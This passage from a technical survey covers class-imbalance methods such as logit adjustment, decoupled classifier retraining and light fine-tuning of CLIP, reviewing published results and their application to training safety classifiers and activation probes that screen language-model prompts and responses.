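Class-balanced sampling, inverse-frequency weights and the adjusted loss each remove the prior, so combining any two at full strength removes it twice. A class that is 256 times rarer than another is then favored by a factor of $256^2$, or about 65,500. In the two-class corpus, applying the 0.0366 threshold to a classifier trained with the adjusted loss is equivalent to flagging anything with an ordinary probability above about 0.0014.

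Shi and colleagues measured the effect in their resampling study, using CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100. All three versions in the table include their context-shift augmentation.

| Correction | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced sampling | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Logit adjustment | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% | 47.2% |
| Both | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

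Adding class-balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised few-shot accuracy by 5.3 points but lowered many-shot accuracy by 13.7 points. Results for the rare classes alone would not show that loss.

Partial corrections combine safely if they add up to one full correction. Menon and colleagues show that the loss stays consistent with half the logit adjustment ($\tau = 1/2$) and class weights of $\pi_y^{-1/2}$ instead of $\pi_y^{-1}$.

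### The price in precision

Lowering the decision threshold for rare classes catches more rare cases but also causes more false alarms, and sometimes the tradeoff isn't worthwhile. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity. With each loss, they fine-tuned three pretrained models on three datasets, using three random seeds, for a total of 162 runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training cells.

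Logit adjustment had the lowest rare-class precision of the six losses, 10.6 points below the best. It raised rare-class recall over ordinary training on every dataset, from 61.0% to 68.5% in the best case. But effective-number weights raised both average recall, by 5.4 points, and precision, by 3.1. Dong and Zhong conclude that logit adjustment mainly moved the decision threshold and did little to separate the cell types better.

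Part of this is expected, because the method is designed to minimise balanced error, which ignores precision. The benchmark also used default settings and chose each model's checkpoint by its F1 score averaged over classes, which penalises false alarms. But the choice of metric cannot explain everything, because plain class weights beat logit adjustment on rare-class recall in two of the three datasets. Two of the three models also had all their layers fine-tuned on data in which some classes had fewer than ten cells, and the distortion found in CLIP would be likely to appear under those conditions.

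### Adjusting by more than the theory prescribes

Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove in *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* that the logit-adjusted loss is Fisher consistent only at $\tau = 1$. But Fisher consistency describes how a loss behaves with unlimited data, and Zhu and colleagues found that $\tau = 1$ was not the best setting on most of their datasets.

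Zhu and colleagues base their explanation on the probabilities that an ordinary network assigns to its own training images. On CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100, the average probability for the 30 rarest classes was about 72% below their actual share of the data. The network underestimates how common rare classes are, which suggests a stronger correction. They call the method generalised balanced softmax, although they acknowledge that the loss is identical to that of Menon and colleagues with a tunable $\tau$.

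On Places-LT, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 1.3 increased average accuracy from 29.4% to 30.1% and few-shot accuracy from 18.5% to 24.2%, but reduced many-shot accuracy from 36.7% to 34.2%. Average accuracy rose more on CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100, from 79.0% to 81.4%. The value of $\tau$ for Places-LT was chosen for its accuracy on the test images, so the gain there is probably slightly overstated. Tuning $\tau$ on validation data takes little compute and is still sensible if that data contains enough rare examples.

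Cortes and colleagues change the shape of the loss. They replace $-\log t$, where $t$ is the adjusted probability of the true class, with $(1-t^q)/q$, and multiply the log priors by $1/(1-q)$. The new loss stays bounded for badly misclassified examples and remains consistent for any $q$ between 0 and 1. At an imbalance ratio of 100, switching from the standard adjusted loss to this one lowered the balanced error from 22.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.2% to 53.7% on CIFAR-100.

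They also show that the guarantee weakens as classes get rarer. For the standard adjusted loss, the bound on excess balanced error grows as one over the smallest class prior, which is a factor of 1,000 when that prior is 0.1%. For a class-weighted loss, it grows only as the square root of that factor, or about 32. These are upper limits, and in the CIFAR-100 experiment the results for the best weighted and adjusted losses were within half a point of each other.

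### Worst-case recall and other constraints

A developer may care less about average recall than about the harm category with the lowest. No fixed set of priors or costs expresses that goal, because the category that needs help changes during training. Narasimhan and Menon handle it with a multiplier $\lambda_y$ for each class:

1. Train for a few steps with the adjusted loss, using $G_y = \lambda_y/\pi_y$.
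2. Measure each class's recall on validation data.
3. Multiply each $\lambda_y$ by $e^{-\omega\,\text{recall}_y}$, where $\omega$ is a step size, and rescale the multipliers to add up to one.
4. Repeat.

Classes with low recall are given more weight relative to the rest. A simpler alternative is to train normally and then search for the logit shifts that give the highest worst-case recall on validation data. The table compares these approaches at an imbalance ratio of 100. For CIFAR-100, worst-case recall is the lower of the average recall over the smallest tenth of the classes and the average recall over the others.

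| Method | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, worst | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.3% | 75.0% | 8.2% | 44.1% |
| Logit adjustment by prior | 66.4% | 79.0% | 21.0% | 47.8% |
| Multipliers as weights | 61.9% | 73.9% | 8.9% | 42.4% |
| Multipliers as logit shifts | 73.1% | 78.6% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Ordinary, then tuned shifts | 71.1% | 76.6% | 45.4% | 45.9% |

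The multipliers work far better as logit shifts than as weights. But tuning the shifts after ordinary training takes much less effort, and it performs nearly as well on CIFAR-10 and better on CIFAR-100.

Both methods used unusually good validation data, with 5,000 images spread evenly over the classes. For CIFAR-10, that meant 500 validation images per class, while the smallest training class had at most 50. A team with 500 labelled examples of its rarest harm would put most of them into training. With fewer validation examples per class, the search can overfit. When Narasimhan and Menon tuned shifts for all 100 CIFAR-100 classes on top of the multiplier method, worst-case recall on test images fell from 10.7% to 6.8%.

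The same scheme can enforce a minimum precision, or a minimum share of predictions for each class, though these goals generally require combining shifts and weights.

### When prevalence changes in use

If harmful requests rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, a threshold set by weighing misses against false alarms should fall. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.83 on the scale of the classifier trained on the half-harmful mix. A threshold chosen for a fixed false positive rate can stay where it is, because under label shift that rate does not depend on prevalence.

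Alsulaimawi proposes updating the prevalence estimate continuously from unlabelled traffic. Averaging the corrected probabilities of recent messages can fail because each probability depends on the current estimate, so errors can feed back into later estimates. Counting only confident predictions biases the estimate downward, because confident "harmless" verdicts greatly outnumber confident "harmful" ones. The proposed algorithm therefore blends in the share of recent messages with a likelihood ratio above 1 and limits how far the estimate can move at each step.

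That second signal avoids the loop but doesn't measure prevalence. Suppose that a likelihood ratio above 1 catches 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 1.09% of messages exceed it, eleven times the true figure. A developer who knows the recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$ can solve for the prevalence instead:

$$\hat\pi' = \frac{\text{share flagged} - F}{R - F}.$$

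This estimate easily picks up the tenfold rise, since the share of flagged messages goes from 1.09% to 1.89%. It is much less reliable for small changes. If the true false positive rate is 1.2% and the developer believes it is 1%, the estimate will be 0.32% when the true prevalence is 0.1%. A new kind of harmless message that the classifier often wrongly flags would look like a wave of harmful requests, and the classifier would flag even more of them once the threshold was updated.

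## Training the representation and the classifier separately

Logit adjustment shifts a trained network's scores without changing the network itself. In decoupled training, the developer trains the whole network on data with its original class proportions, then freezes the deep layers and rebalances only the linear classifier on top. Kang and colleagues used this method to investigate whether resampling helps rare classes by improving the representation or merely by moving the boundaries between classes.

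### How decoupled training works

1. Train all layers in the ordinary way, drawing every example equally often.
2. Freeze the deep layers, which fixes the representation $z$ of each input.
3. Replace or rescale the linear classifier so that it treats the classes more equally.

Kang and colleagues tried four versions of the last step. One of them, classifier retraining, resets the weights $W$ and constants $b$ to random values and trains only these for 10 epochs with class-balanced sampling.

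Weight normalisation needs no further training. It drops the constants and divides each class's column of weights by a power of that column's length:

$$\tilde w_j = \frac{w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert^{\tau}}.$$

The exponent $\tau$ (unrelated to the $\tau$ in logit adjustment) ranges from 0, which changes nothing, to 1, which gives every column the same length. Suppose a common class has a column of length 2 and a logit of 3, while a rare class has a column of length 1 and a logit of 2. With $\tau = 1$, the logits become 1.5 and 2, so the prediction changes from the common class to the rare one.

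Learned scaling also keeps the direction of each column, but learns one multiplier per class using class-balanced sampling:

$$\tilde w_j = f_j\,w_j.$$

The nearest-class-mean method drops the linear classifier altogether. It averages the representations of each class's training examples, then assigns a new input to the class whose average points in the most similar direction:

$$\mu_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=j} z_i, \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_j \frac{z^\top \mu_j}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert \mu_j\rVert}.$$

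### Retraining one layer or all of them

To see which layers benefit from rebalanced data, Kang and colleagues compared retraining their whole ImageNet-LT network, a ResNeXt-50, with retraining only its last layers.

| Layers retrained | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
| All, full learning rate | 55.4% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 46.3% |
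| All, a tenth of that rate | 61.9% | 45.6% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Last block and classifier | 61.4% | 45.8% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Classifier only | 61.5% | 46.2% | 27.0% | 49.5% |

Retraining only the classifier gave the best overall result. It raised accuracy on rare (few-shot) classes by 19.3 points and reduced accuracy on common (many-shot) classes by 4.4. Class-balanced sampling from the start of training reduced accuracy on common classes by about the same amount, but improved accuracy on rare classes less than half as much.

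The ordinary network had therefore already learned features that distinguish many of the rare classes, but its classifier used them poorly. Kang and colleagues also tried the other sampling rules in the first stage, and ordinary sampling produced the best representation overall.

"Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition" suggests that data imbalance "might not be an issue" in learning good representations, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that broad. All the networks learned from the same skewed set of photographs, so the comparison shows only that resampling those photographs does not improve the representation. More photographs of the rare classes still might. The best network in the table also misclassifies 73% of few-shot test images. Some of those errors may come from weak features and some from the difficulty of placing a boundary with only five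 examples, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

The four ways of rebalancing the classifier gave similar overall results. Classifier retraining scores slightly higher here than in the table above because these figures come from a separate comparison.

| Classifier | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Normalised weights | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
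| Learned scaling | 60.2% | 47.2% | 30.3% | 49.9% |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6% | 45.3% | 28.1% | 47.3% |

Learned scaling did best even though it adjusts only 1,000 numbers, one per class. On this dataset, the columns of $W$ already had useful directions and mainly needed different lengths.

### Better features and a fairer comparison

Later work improved the representation without changing how the first stage samples the data. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, while training a network on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. Overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 46.1%, but accuracy on rare (few-shot) classes rose only from 11.4% to 12.2%. Most of the improvement on these classes came when the second stage rebalanced the classifier.

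The second stage also needed a penalty. Retraining the classifier with class weights alone reached 47.1%, and adding weight decay raised this to 52.4%. This fits the earlier finding that class weights lose their effect unless something stops the parameters from growing. Capping the length of each column brought accuracy to 53.4%, with 32.6% on few-shot classes. Retraining the last two layers instead of one made almost no difference (53.6%), and retraining the last five lowered accuracy to 51.5%, which supports Kang and colleagues' case for leaving the deep layers unchanged. Alshammari and colleagues tuned their settings on the same CIFAR-100 images they used to report accuracy, so these figures are probably a little too high.

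Methods for retraining the classifier are hard to compare when they are tested on different representations. *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested many of them on one frozen representation, trained with Alshammari and colleagues' recipe. The original classifier scored 48.4%. Effective-number weights did best of the established methods, with 54.3% overall and 37.5% on few-shot classes. Weight normalisation reached 53.0% and post-hoc logit adjustment 52.5%. Learned scaling, which did best on ImageNet-LT, reached only 49.0%. The best way to rebalance a classifier evidently depends on the features it uses. Since each option takes little compute once the features are frozen, a developer can try several on validation data.

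### Why weight normalisation can fail with Adam

Weight normalisation assumes that common classes have longer weight columns. Menon and colleagues checked this by training the same small network with two optimisers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at an imbalance ratio of 100. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, column length closely followed class size. Under Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, column length was either unrelated to class size or greater for rarer classes.

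The two optimisers gave similar balanced errors, so the Adam networks needed correcting just as much. But dividing by column length helps rare classes only if their columns are shorter, and it puts them at a further disadvantage if their columns are longer. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close relative of it, so weight normalisation may not transfer to those models. Menon and colleagues tested only small image networks, but developers can check a trained classifier by plotting its column lengths against its class sizes.

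Lu and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust the column lengths. Adding the same vector $v$ to every column of $W$ changes the lengths but shifts all the logits for an input by the same amount, $v^\top z$, so softmax returns the same probabilities. Two classifiers can therefore make identical predictions and have quite different column lengths.

Dividing by the class prior instead of the length avoids the dependence on the optimiser, but it makes negative logits more negative. For a rare class with a prior of 0.01, division lowers a logit of $-1$ to $-100$, making the class even less likely to be chosen. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of the prior instead, which raises the same logit to about 3.6.

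Even with the optimiser that suits it, weight normalisation needs careful tuning. In Menon and colleagues' comparison on iNaturalist, setting $\tau = 1$ raised the balanced error from 38.7% to 48.1%, while the best $\tau$ lowered it to 34.1%, about what logit adjustment achieves without tuning. Kang and colleagues found that choosing $\tau$ by accuracy on the training images works well on ImageNet-LT. On Places-LT, however, this method gave 0.6, while the validation images gave 0.8, and using 0.6 instead of 0.8 reduced few-shot accuracy from 31.8% to 25.3%.

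A safety classifier with a single harm score has only one column of weights, so normalising it rescales every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Retraining the last layer can change the ranking because it can change the relative influence of the features. It is therefore useful when a common class contains a rare kind of input, a problem that logit adjustment cannot fix.

### Last-layer retraining for rare subgroups

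In the Waterbirds dataset, most training images of waterbirds have water in the background, and most images of landbirds have land. The two groups with matching backgrounds have 3,498 and 1,057 training images, and the two mismatched groups have 184 and 56. A network can score well by using the background, then fail on the few waterbirds that appear on land. The background is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Rebalancing the two classes would leave the mismatched birds rare within each class.

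Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, rebalance the groups instead. They train the network normally and freeze its deep layers. They then build a balanced set from held-out data by keeping every example of the smallest group and randomly sampling the same number from each of the others. They fit a new linear classifier on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

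The table shows accuracy on the group where it is lowest, and mean accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. In CelebA, the network sorts photographs of celebrities by hair colour, and blond men make up 1% of the data. In MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the misleading cue.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
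|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Of these datasets, CivilComments is the closest to a safety classifier's task. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy on it by 14.5 points, but also raised the mean error rate from 7.9% to 12.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues also report results for Just Train Twice, which trains one model to find difficult examples and then gives those examples more weight when training a second. It reached nearly the same worst-group accuracy, 69.3%, with a mean error rate of 8.9%. Last-layer retraining needs much less compute, but a developer with enough compute for a second full training run might reasonably prefer Just Train Twice for toxicity classification.

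More elaborate training may do little to improve the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO, which uses group labels throughout training to minimise the loss of the worst-served group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% for the ordinary model and 90.0% for the group DRO model. Across six datasets, two of them text, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after last-layer retraining. The choice of pretraining and architecture made a much larger difference.

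A safety classifier's developer therefore needs group labels only for a modest held-out set, not for all the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training examples for the last layer worked significantly less well, but holding out examples of a very rare harm leaves fewer for learning the features. The developer also has to know that the subgroup exists. A reward model's last layer is linear too, so the same approach could be tried with held-out preference pairs, balanced across kinds of prompt.

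Accuracy on the worst-performing group can improve while accuracy on other groups falls. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

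### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Kang and colleagues' networks learned their features from the skewed ImageNet-LT data, but most developers now start from a model already trained on much broader data. Skewed data may also do less harm in self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. *On Representation Learning Under Class Imbalance* reports that such pretraining is insensitive to class imbalance. Developers who start from a pretrained model must decide how much of it to change.

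Shi and colleagues compared several answers on ImageNet-LT using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. Without further training, CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The results below average predictions over several altered copies of each image, so they are higher than those reported earlier for the same model.

| What training changes | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
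|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% | 68.3% |
| Classifier only | 77.6% | 73.7% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| Every layer | 82.2% | 73.9% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Arbitrary small share of weights | 80.9% | 76.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Small added modules | 81.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Full fine-tuning and classifier-only training perform equally well overall, but full fine-tuning is 14 points worse on the rare classes, where it also does worse than the model before fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning, which updates a small share of the weights or adds small trainable modules, keeps most of the gain on common classes and also improves the rare ones.

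Light fine-tuning alone did not achieve this. With added modules and ordinary cross-entropy, few-shot accuracy was 33.7%. The logit-adjusted loss raised it to 61.7%, and starting each class's weights from CLIP's representation of the class name, instead of from random values, raised it to 71.5%. The name supplies information about a rare class that its few images lack. A safety classifier's weights could similarly start from the representation of a written definition of each category of harm.

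Without these corrections, fine-tuning can raise accuracy on common classes while lowering it on rare ones. In *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP across 20 participants, who each kept their own data and shared only weight updates. They used LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the model's weights. After 100 rounds on ImageNet-LT, many-shot accuracy had risen from 67.9% to 80.9%, while few-shot accuracy had fallen from 66.7% to 52.9%. Overall accuracy rose by three points, so a developer tracking only that number would have missed the decline on rare classes. Hou and colleagues report that logit adjustment did not fully restore the original balance in this setting.

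Their remedy keeps training from working against the original model. At each step they compute two gradients: $g$ from the ordinary loss, and $a$ from a loss that measures disagreement with the untrained model's predictions. If the two conflict ($g^\top a < 0$), they remove the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a.$$

With LoRA, this kept few-shot accuracy at 66.3% and still raised many-shot accuracy to 78.9%. The method relies on the original model already recognising the rare classes well, as CLIP does in ordinary photographs. A language model that barely recognises a rare harm has little accuracy on that harm to preserve. Data was also spread unevenly across participants, which may have made the original damage worse than it would be in ordinary fine-tuning.

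### Averaging models trained on subsamples

*LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared light and full fine-tuning of CLIP on versions of CIFAR-100 with three imbalance ratios and 11 proportions of common to rare classes. On average, light fine-tuning scored higher on the rare classes (76.4% to 70.2%) and lower on the common ones (84.3% to 87.0%). It did best when most classes were rare, while full fine-tuning did better when most were common, a difference that the imbalance ratio alone does not capture.

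Their own method tries to get both benefits by averaging the weights of several models. It draws subsets of the training data with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 4 and so on, discarding fewer common examples each time, and fully fine-tunes a copy of CLIP on each. Starting from the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, it then merges the copies in order, from the most balanced subset to the least:

$$\theta_n \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta_n + \lambda\,\theta_{n-1}.$$

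A larger $\lambda$ keeps the result closer to the pretrained model and the balanced subsets. Finally, the method retrains the classifier on all the data with the logit-adjusted loss. This produces a single model, so running it takes no more compute than running any other single model.

On a long-tailed version of Tiny ImageNet, with rare classes defined as those with at most 100 images, the results were as follows.

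| Method | Common classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 83.4% | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| Light fine-tuning | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.1% |
| Average of 16 models trained on all the data | 85.9% | 73.0% | 77.6% |
| Average of 16 models trained on subsets | 85.0% | 75.2% | 78.6% |

Averaging of any kind accounts for most of the improvement over full fine-tuning, and the subsets add about a point. Compared with light fine-tuning, the method gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-100 but 0.4 on ImageNet-LT, and it lost 0.9 on iNaturalist, where most classes are rare. It also took 17 training runs on Tiny ImageNet, although most used reduced data and could run in parallel. Light fine-tuning is the more sensible starting point for a small team.

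Retraining the classifier added half a point to the subset average, but it did not improve light fine-tuning (77.1% before and 77.0% after) or the ordinary average. Those models had already trained on all the data with the logit-adjusted loss, so a second stage had little left to correct.

### What a frozen representation leaves out

If the deep layers give a harmful request and a harmless one the same representation, every classifier on top of them must give both the same score, so reweighting the last layer cannot separate them. Even when the representations differ, a linear classifier can use the difference only if a weighted sum of the features captures it. Adding layers to the classifier does not easily solve this. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-LT, accuracy fell from 49.4% with one layer to 48.0% with two and 47.7% with three.

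Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this limit with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. The label depended on the bottom half, but the top half agreed with it in all or nearly all of the training images. When the halves always agreed, the network relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on images where they disagreed. A new linear classifier could still recover the right feature from the frozen layers for easier bottom halves, such as coats and dresses, but not reliably for cars and trucks. When 1% of the training images broke the pattern, the new classifier recovered the feature with high accuracy in every version. A few counterexamples in the first stage can therefore determine whether retraining the last layer is enough to fix the model.

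An easy but misleading cue may keep a network from fully learning the useful feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds that such cues slow the learning of useful features and remain in the network's representation even after it has learned those features well. A new classifier trained on that representation with too few examples could rely on the cues again.

Pretrained features also have gaps. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tested CLIP on chest X-rays, which look very different from most of its training images. A linear classifier on the frozen model had a balanced accuracy of 17.5%, compared with 38.0% for full fine-tuning and 38.5% for light fine-tuning. On iNaturalist, where the classes are closely related species, the corresponding figures were 60.4%, 76.1% and 79.1%. The same comparison would be a useful test before building a safety classifier on a language model's frozen activations.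 If fine-tuning does much better than a balanced linear classifier on held-out examples of the rare harm, the frozen features lack information needed to detect that harm, and further work on the last layer will not add it.

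## Training a safety classifier when harmful examples are rare

Researchers developed most of these methods on photographs, and few have compared them on classifiers that screen language models. The existing comparisons are small and rarely show whether a method improved the classifier or only moved its decision threshold. They still give a developer some basis for deciding what to try first.

### Six strategies on one corpus

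Mishra and colleagues tested six ways of handling imbalance on their corpus of 41,944 prompt-response pairs, of which 3.66% are harmful. Seven open-weight language models answered about 6,000 prompts, and another language model judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from any model. The 1,535 harmful pairs come from these prompts, about three each, so they are less varied than 1,535 pairs from different prompts would be.

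Two of the five fine-tuned classifiers, ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 detector and Prompt-Guard-2, are small models built to spot attacks in prompts. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are larger models that output their verdict as text, and LAYA puts a small decision layer on top of a text encoder. The six training strategies were ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss.

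Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share of the training data to 20%, well short of full balance. With roughly 1,090 harmful pairs, reaching 20% requires either repeating each of them about 6.5 times or discarding about 85% of the harmless pairs.

For each classifier, Mishra and colleagues kept the strategy with the highest recall on validation data and used F1 to choose between strategies whose recall was within 0.02 of each other. They set the decision threshold to maximise F1 on the same data. The table shows results on 6,998 test pairs.

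| Classifier | Selected strategy | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.683 | 64.4% | 75.5% | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.646 | 61.3% | 75.1% | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.885 | 74.9% | 87.6% | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.685 | 57.6% | 75.9% | 0.655 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.706 | 60.3% | 71.5% | 0.654 |

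No strategy was consistently best. Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning works poorly at this level of imbalance, yet they selected it for DeBERTa-v3 under their own rule. They tabulate test results only for the selected strategies, so the size of the differences between strategies is unknown. Llama Guard 3's lead is not evidence that weighted losses help, because it is also a different model from the other four.

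Some of the selections may be due to chance. The validation data covers 749 prompts. At the corpus's average rates, about 65 of them would produce harmful pairs, for a total of about 190 pairs. A gap of 0.02 in recall would then be about four pairs. If all 190 pairs were independent, a recall of 0.75 would have a standard error of about 0.03. The actual standard error would likely be larger because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

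Choosing a strategy by its recall also favours those that flag more examples. Mishra and colleagues do not say which threshold they used for this comparison. If it was 0.5, oversampling had an unfair advantage, because raising the harmful share to 20% multiplies the predicted odds of harm by about 6.5 without improving how the classifier ranks examples. Comparing recall at the same false positive rate would have avoided this problem.

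Fine-tuning on the corpus's own labels clearly helped. It raised Llama Guard 3's AUPRC from 0.252 to 0.885, although WildGuard's rose only from 0.615 to 0.685. Including the response clearly helped too. Given only the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.052, barely above chance, and the other four classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51. All five had trained with responses, so a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. With the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on full responses.

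Even the best classifier would raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic. Llama Guard 3's results imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, so if 0.1% of pairs were harmful, its precision would fall to about 7.5%.

### Natural and balanced training data

*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compares training on data with the natural share of harmful prompts to training on balanced data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to recognise unsafe prompts in Taiwanese usage, many of which existing guards miss because of local slang and the mixing of Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Their main training set has 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% are unsafe. The balanced version has about the same number of unsafe prompts but less than a tenth of the safe ones. A smaller balanced version leaves out the unsafe prompts that a language model had generated from safe ones.

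| Training data | Prompts | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 16,267 | 99.2% | 94.0% | 0.2% | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| Balanced | 2,336 | 96.2% | 96.2% | 0.9% | 0.962 | 0.950 |
| Balanced, no generated prompts | 1,078 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% | 0.956 | 0.952 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training with the natural share of unsafe prompts helps the model avoid flagging too much, but shifting the decision threshold would produce the same pattern. By the prior-correction formula, a threshold of 50% after balanced training is equivalent to one of about 7.2% after natural training. The balanced model should therefore catch more unsafe prompts and raise more false alarms, as it did.

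The test set has only 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe. The natural model wrongly flagged one safe prompt and missed eight unsafe ones, while the balanced model made five errors of each kind. Their totals are nine and ten errors, and the difference in false positives is only four prompts. The safe prompts may also have been easy to classify, because Chu and colleagues took them from text that automated screening had scored as low in toxicity.

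Moving the threshold cannot change AUPRC, so the difference in AUPRC needs another explanation. It could be chance, or the balanced model may have done worse because it was trained on far fewer safe prompts. Halving the balanced set again left AUPRC almost unchanged, which is some evidence against the second explanation. A clearer test would be to train on all the safe prompts with and without class weights, then compare recall at the same false positive rate.

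### Keeping the harmless examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, isolated the value of extra negative examples. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations without changing the model, to detect spam and dishonest answers. They compared probes trained on many negatives with probes trained on only as many negatives as positives, measuring AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate. The linear probes used class weights, so the extra negatives did not shift the prior.

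With one to ten positives, training on all 1,750 negatives raised the AUROC of the five best spam probes by 0.045 on average and their recall by 9.3 points. For dishonesty, with 340 negatives, AUROC rose by 0.055 and recall by 3.4 points. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC barely rose, but recall still improved by 1.5 points for spam and 4.1 for dishonesty. Discarding harmless examples therefore reduces AUROC most when there are few harmful ones.

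The negatives also need to resemble the traffic the classifier will see. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points with one to ten positives and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150 positives.

Using a language model to double the number of spam examples raised the probes' recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling it with real examples. Generating enough examples to multiply the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the language model's style. Spam is a much simpler concept than most harms, so a safety classifier might get worse with even fewer generated examples.

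### Probes as a form of decoupled training

Training a probe is the second stage of decoupled training, because the language model's pretraining has already supplied the representation. The main difference from the image experiments is that the skewed safety data never shapes the representation.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much of a model needs retraining to detect harmful prompts. They trained on about 70,000 generated prompts, half seeking help with biological weapons and half harmless. Retraining only the last layer of a large model slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about 25% as much computation as the main model. A linear probe, which added almost no computation, matched a separate classifier that used about 2% as much as the main model. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers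 brought no clear improvement over retraining one. They made these comparisons at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The partly retrained classifiers had much higher validation loss than fully trained ones that performed equally well on the test data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representation helps with unfamiliar inputs. A developer who chose between the two by validation loss could wrongly reject the partly retrained classifier, which takes less compute.

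A probe that reads a response as it is written faces another kind of imbalance, because a harmful exchange has one label but may consist mostly of harmless tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* addresses this by weighting the tokens within each exchange. It averages the probe's logit over 16 tokens at a time to get $\bar z_t$, and uses the loss

$$\ell = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}},$$

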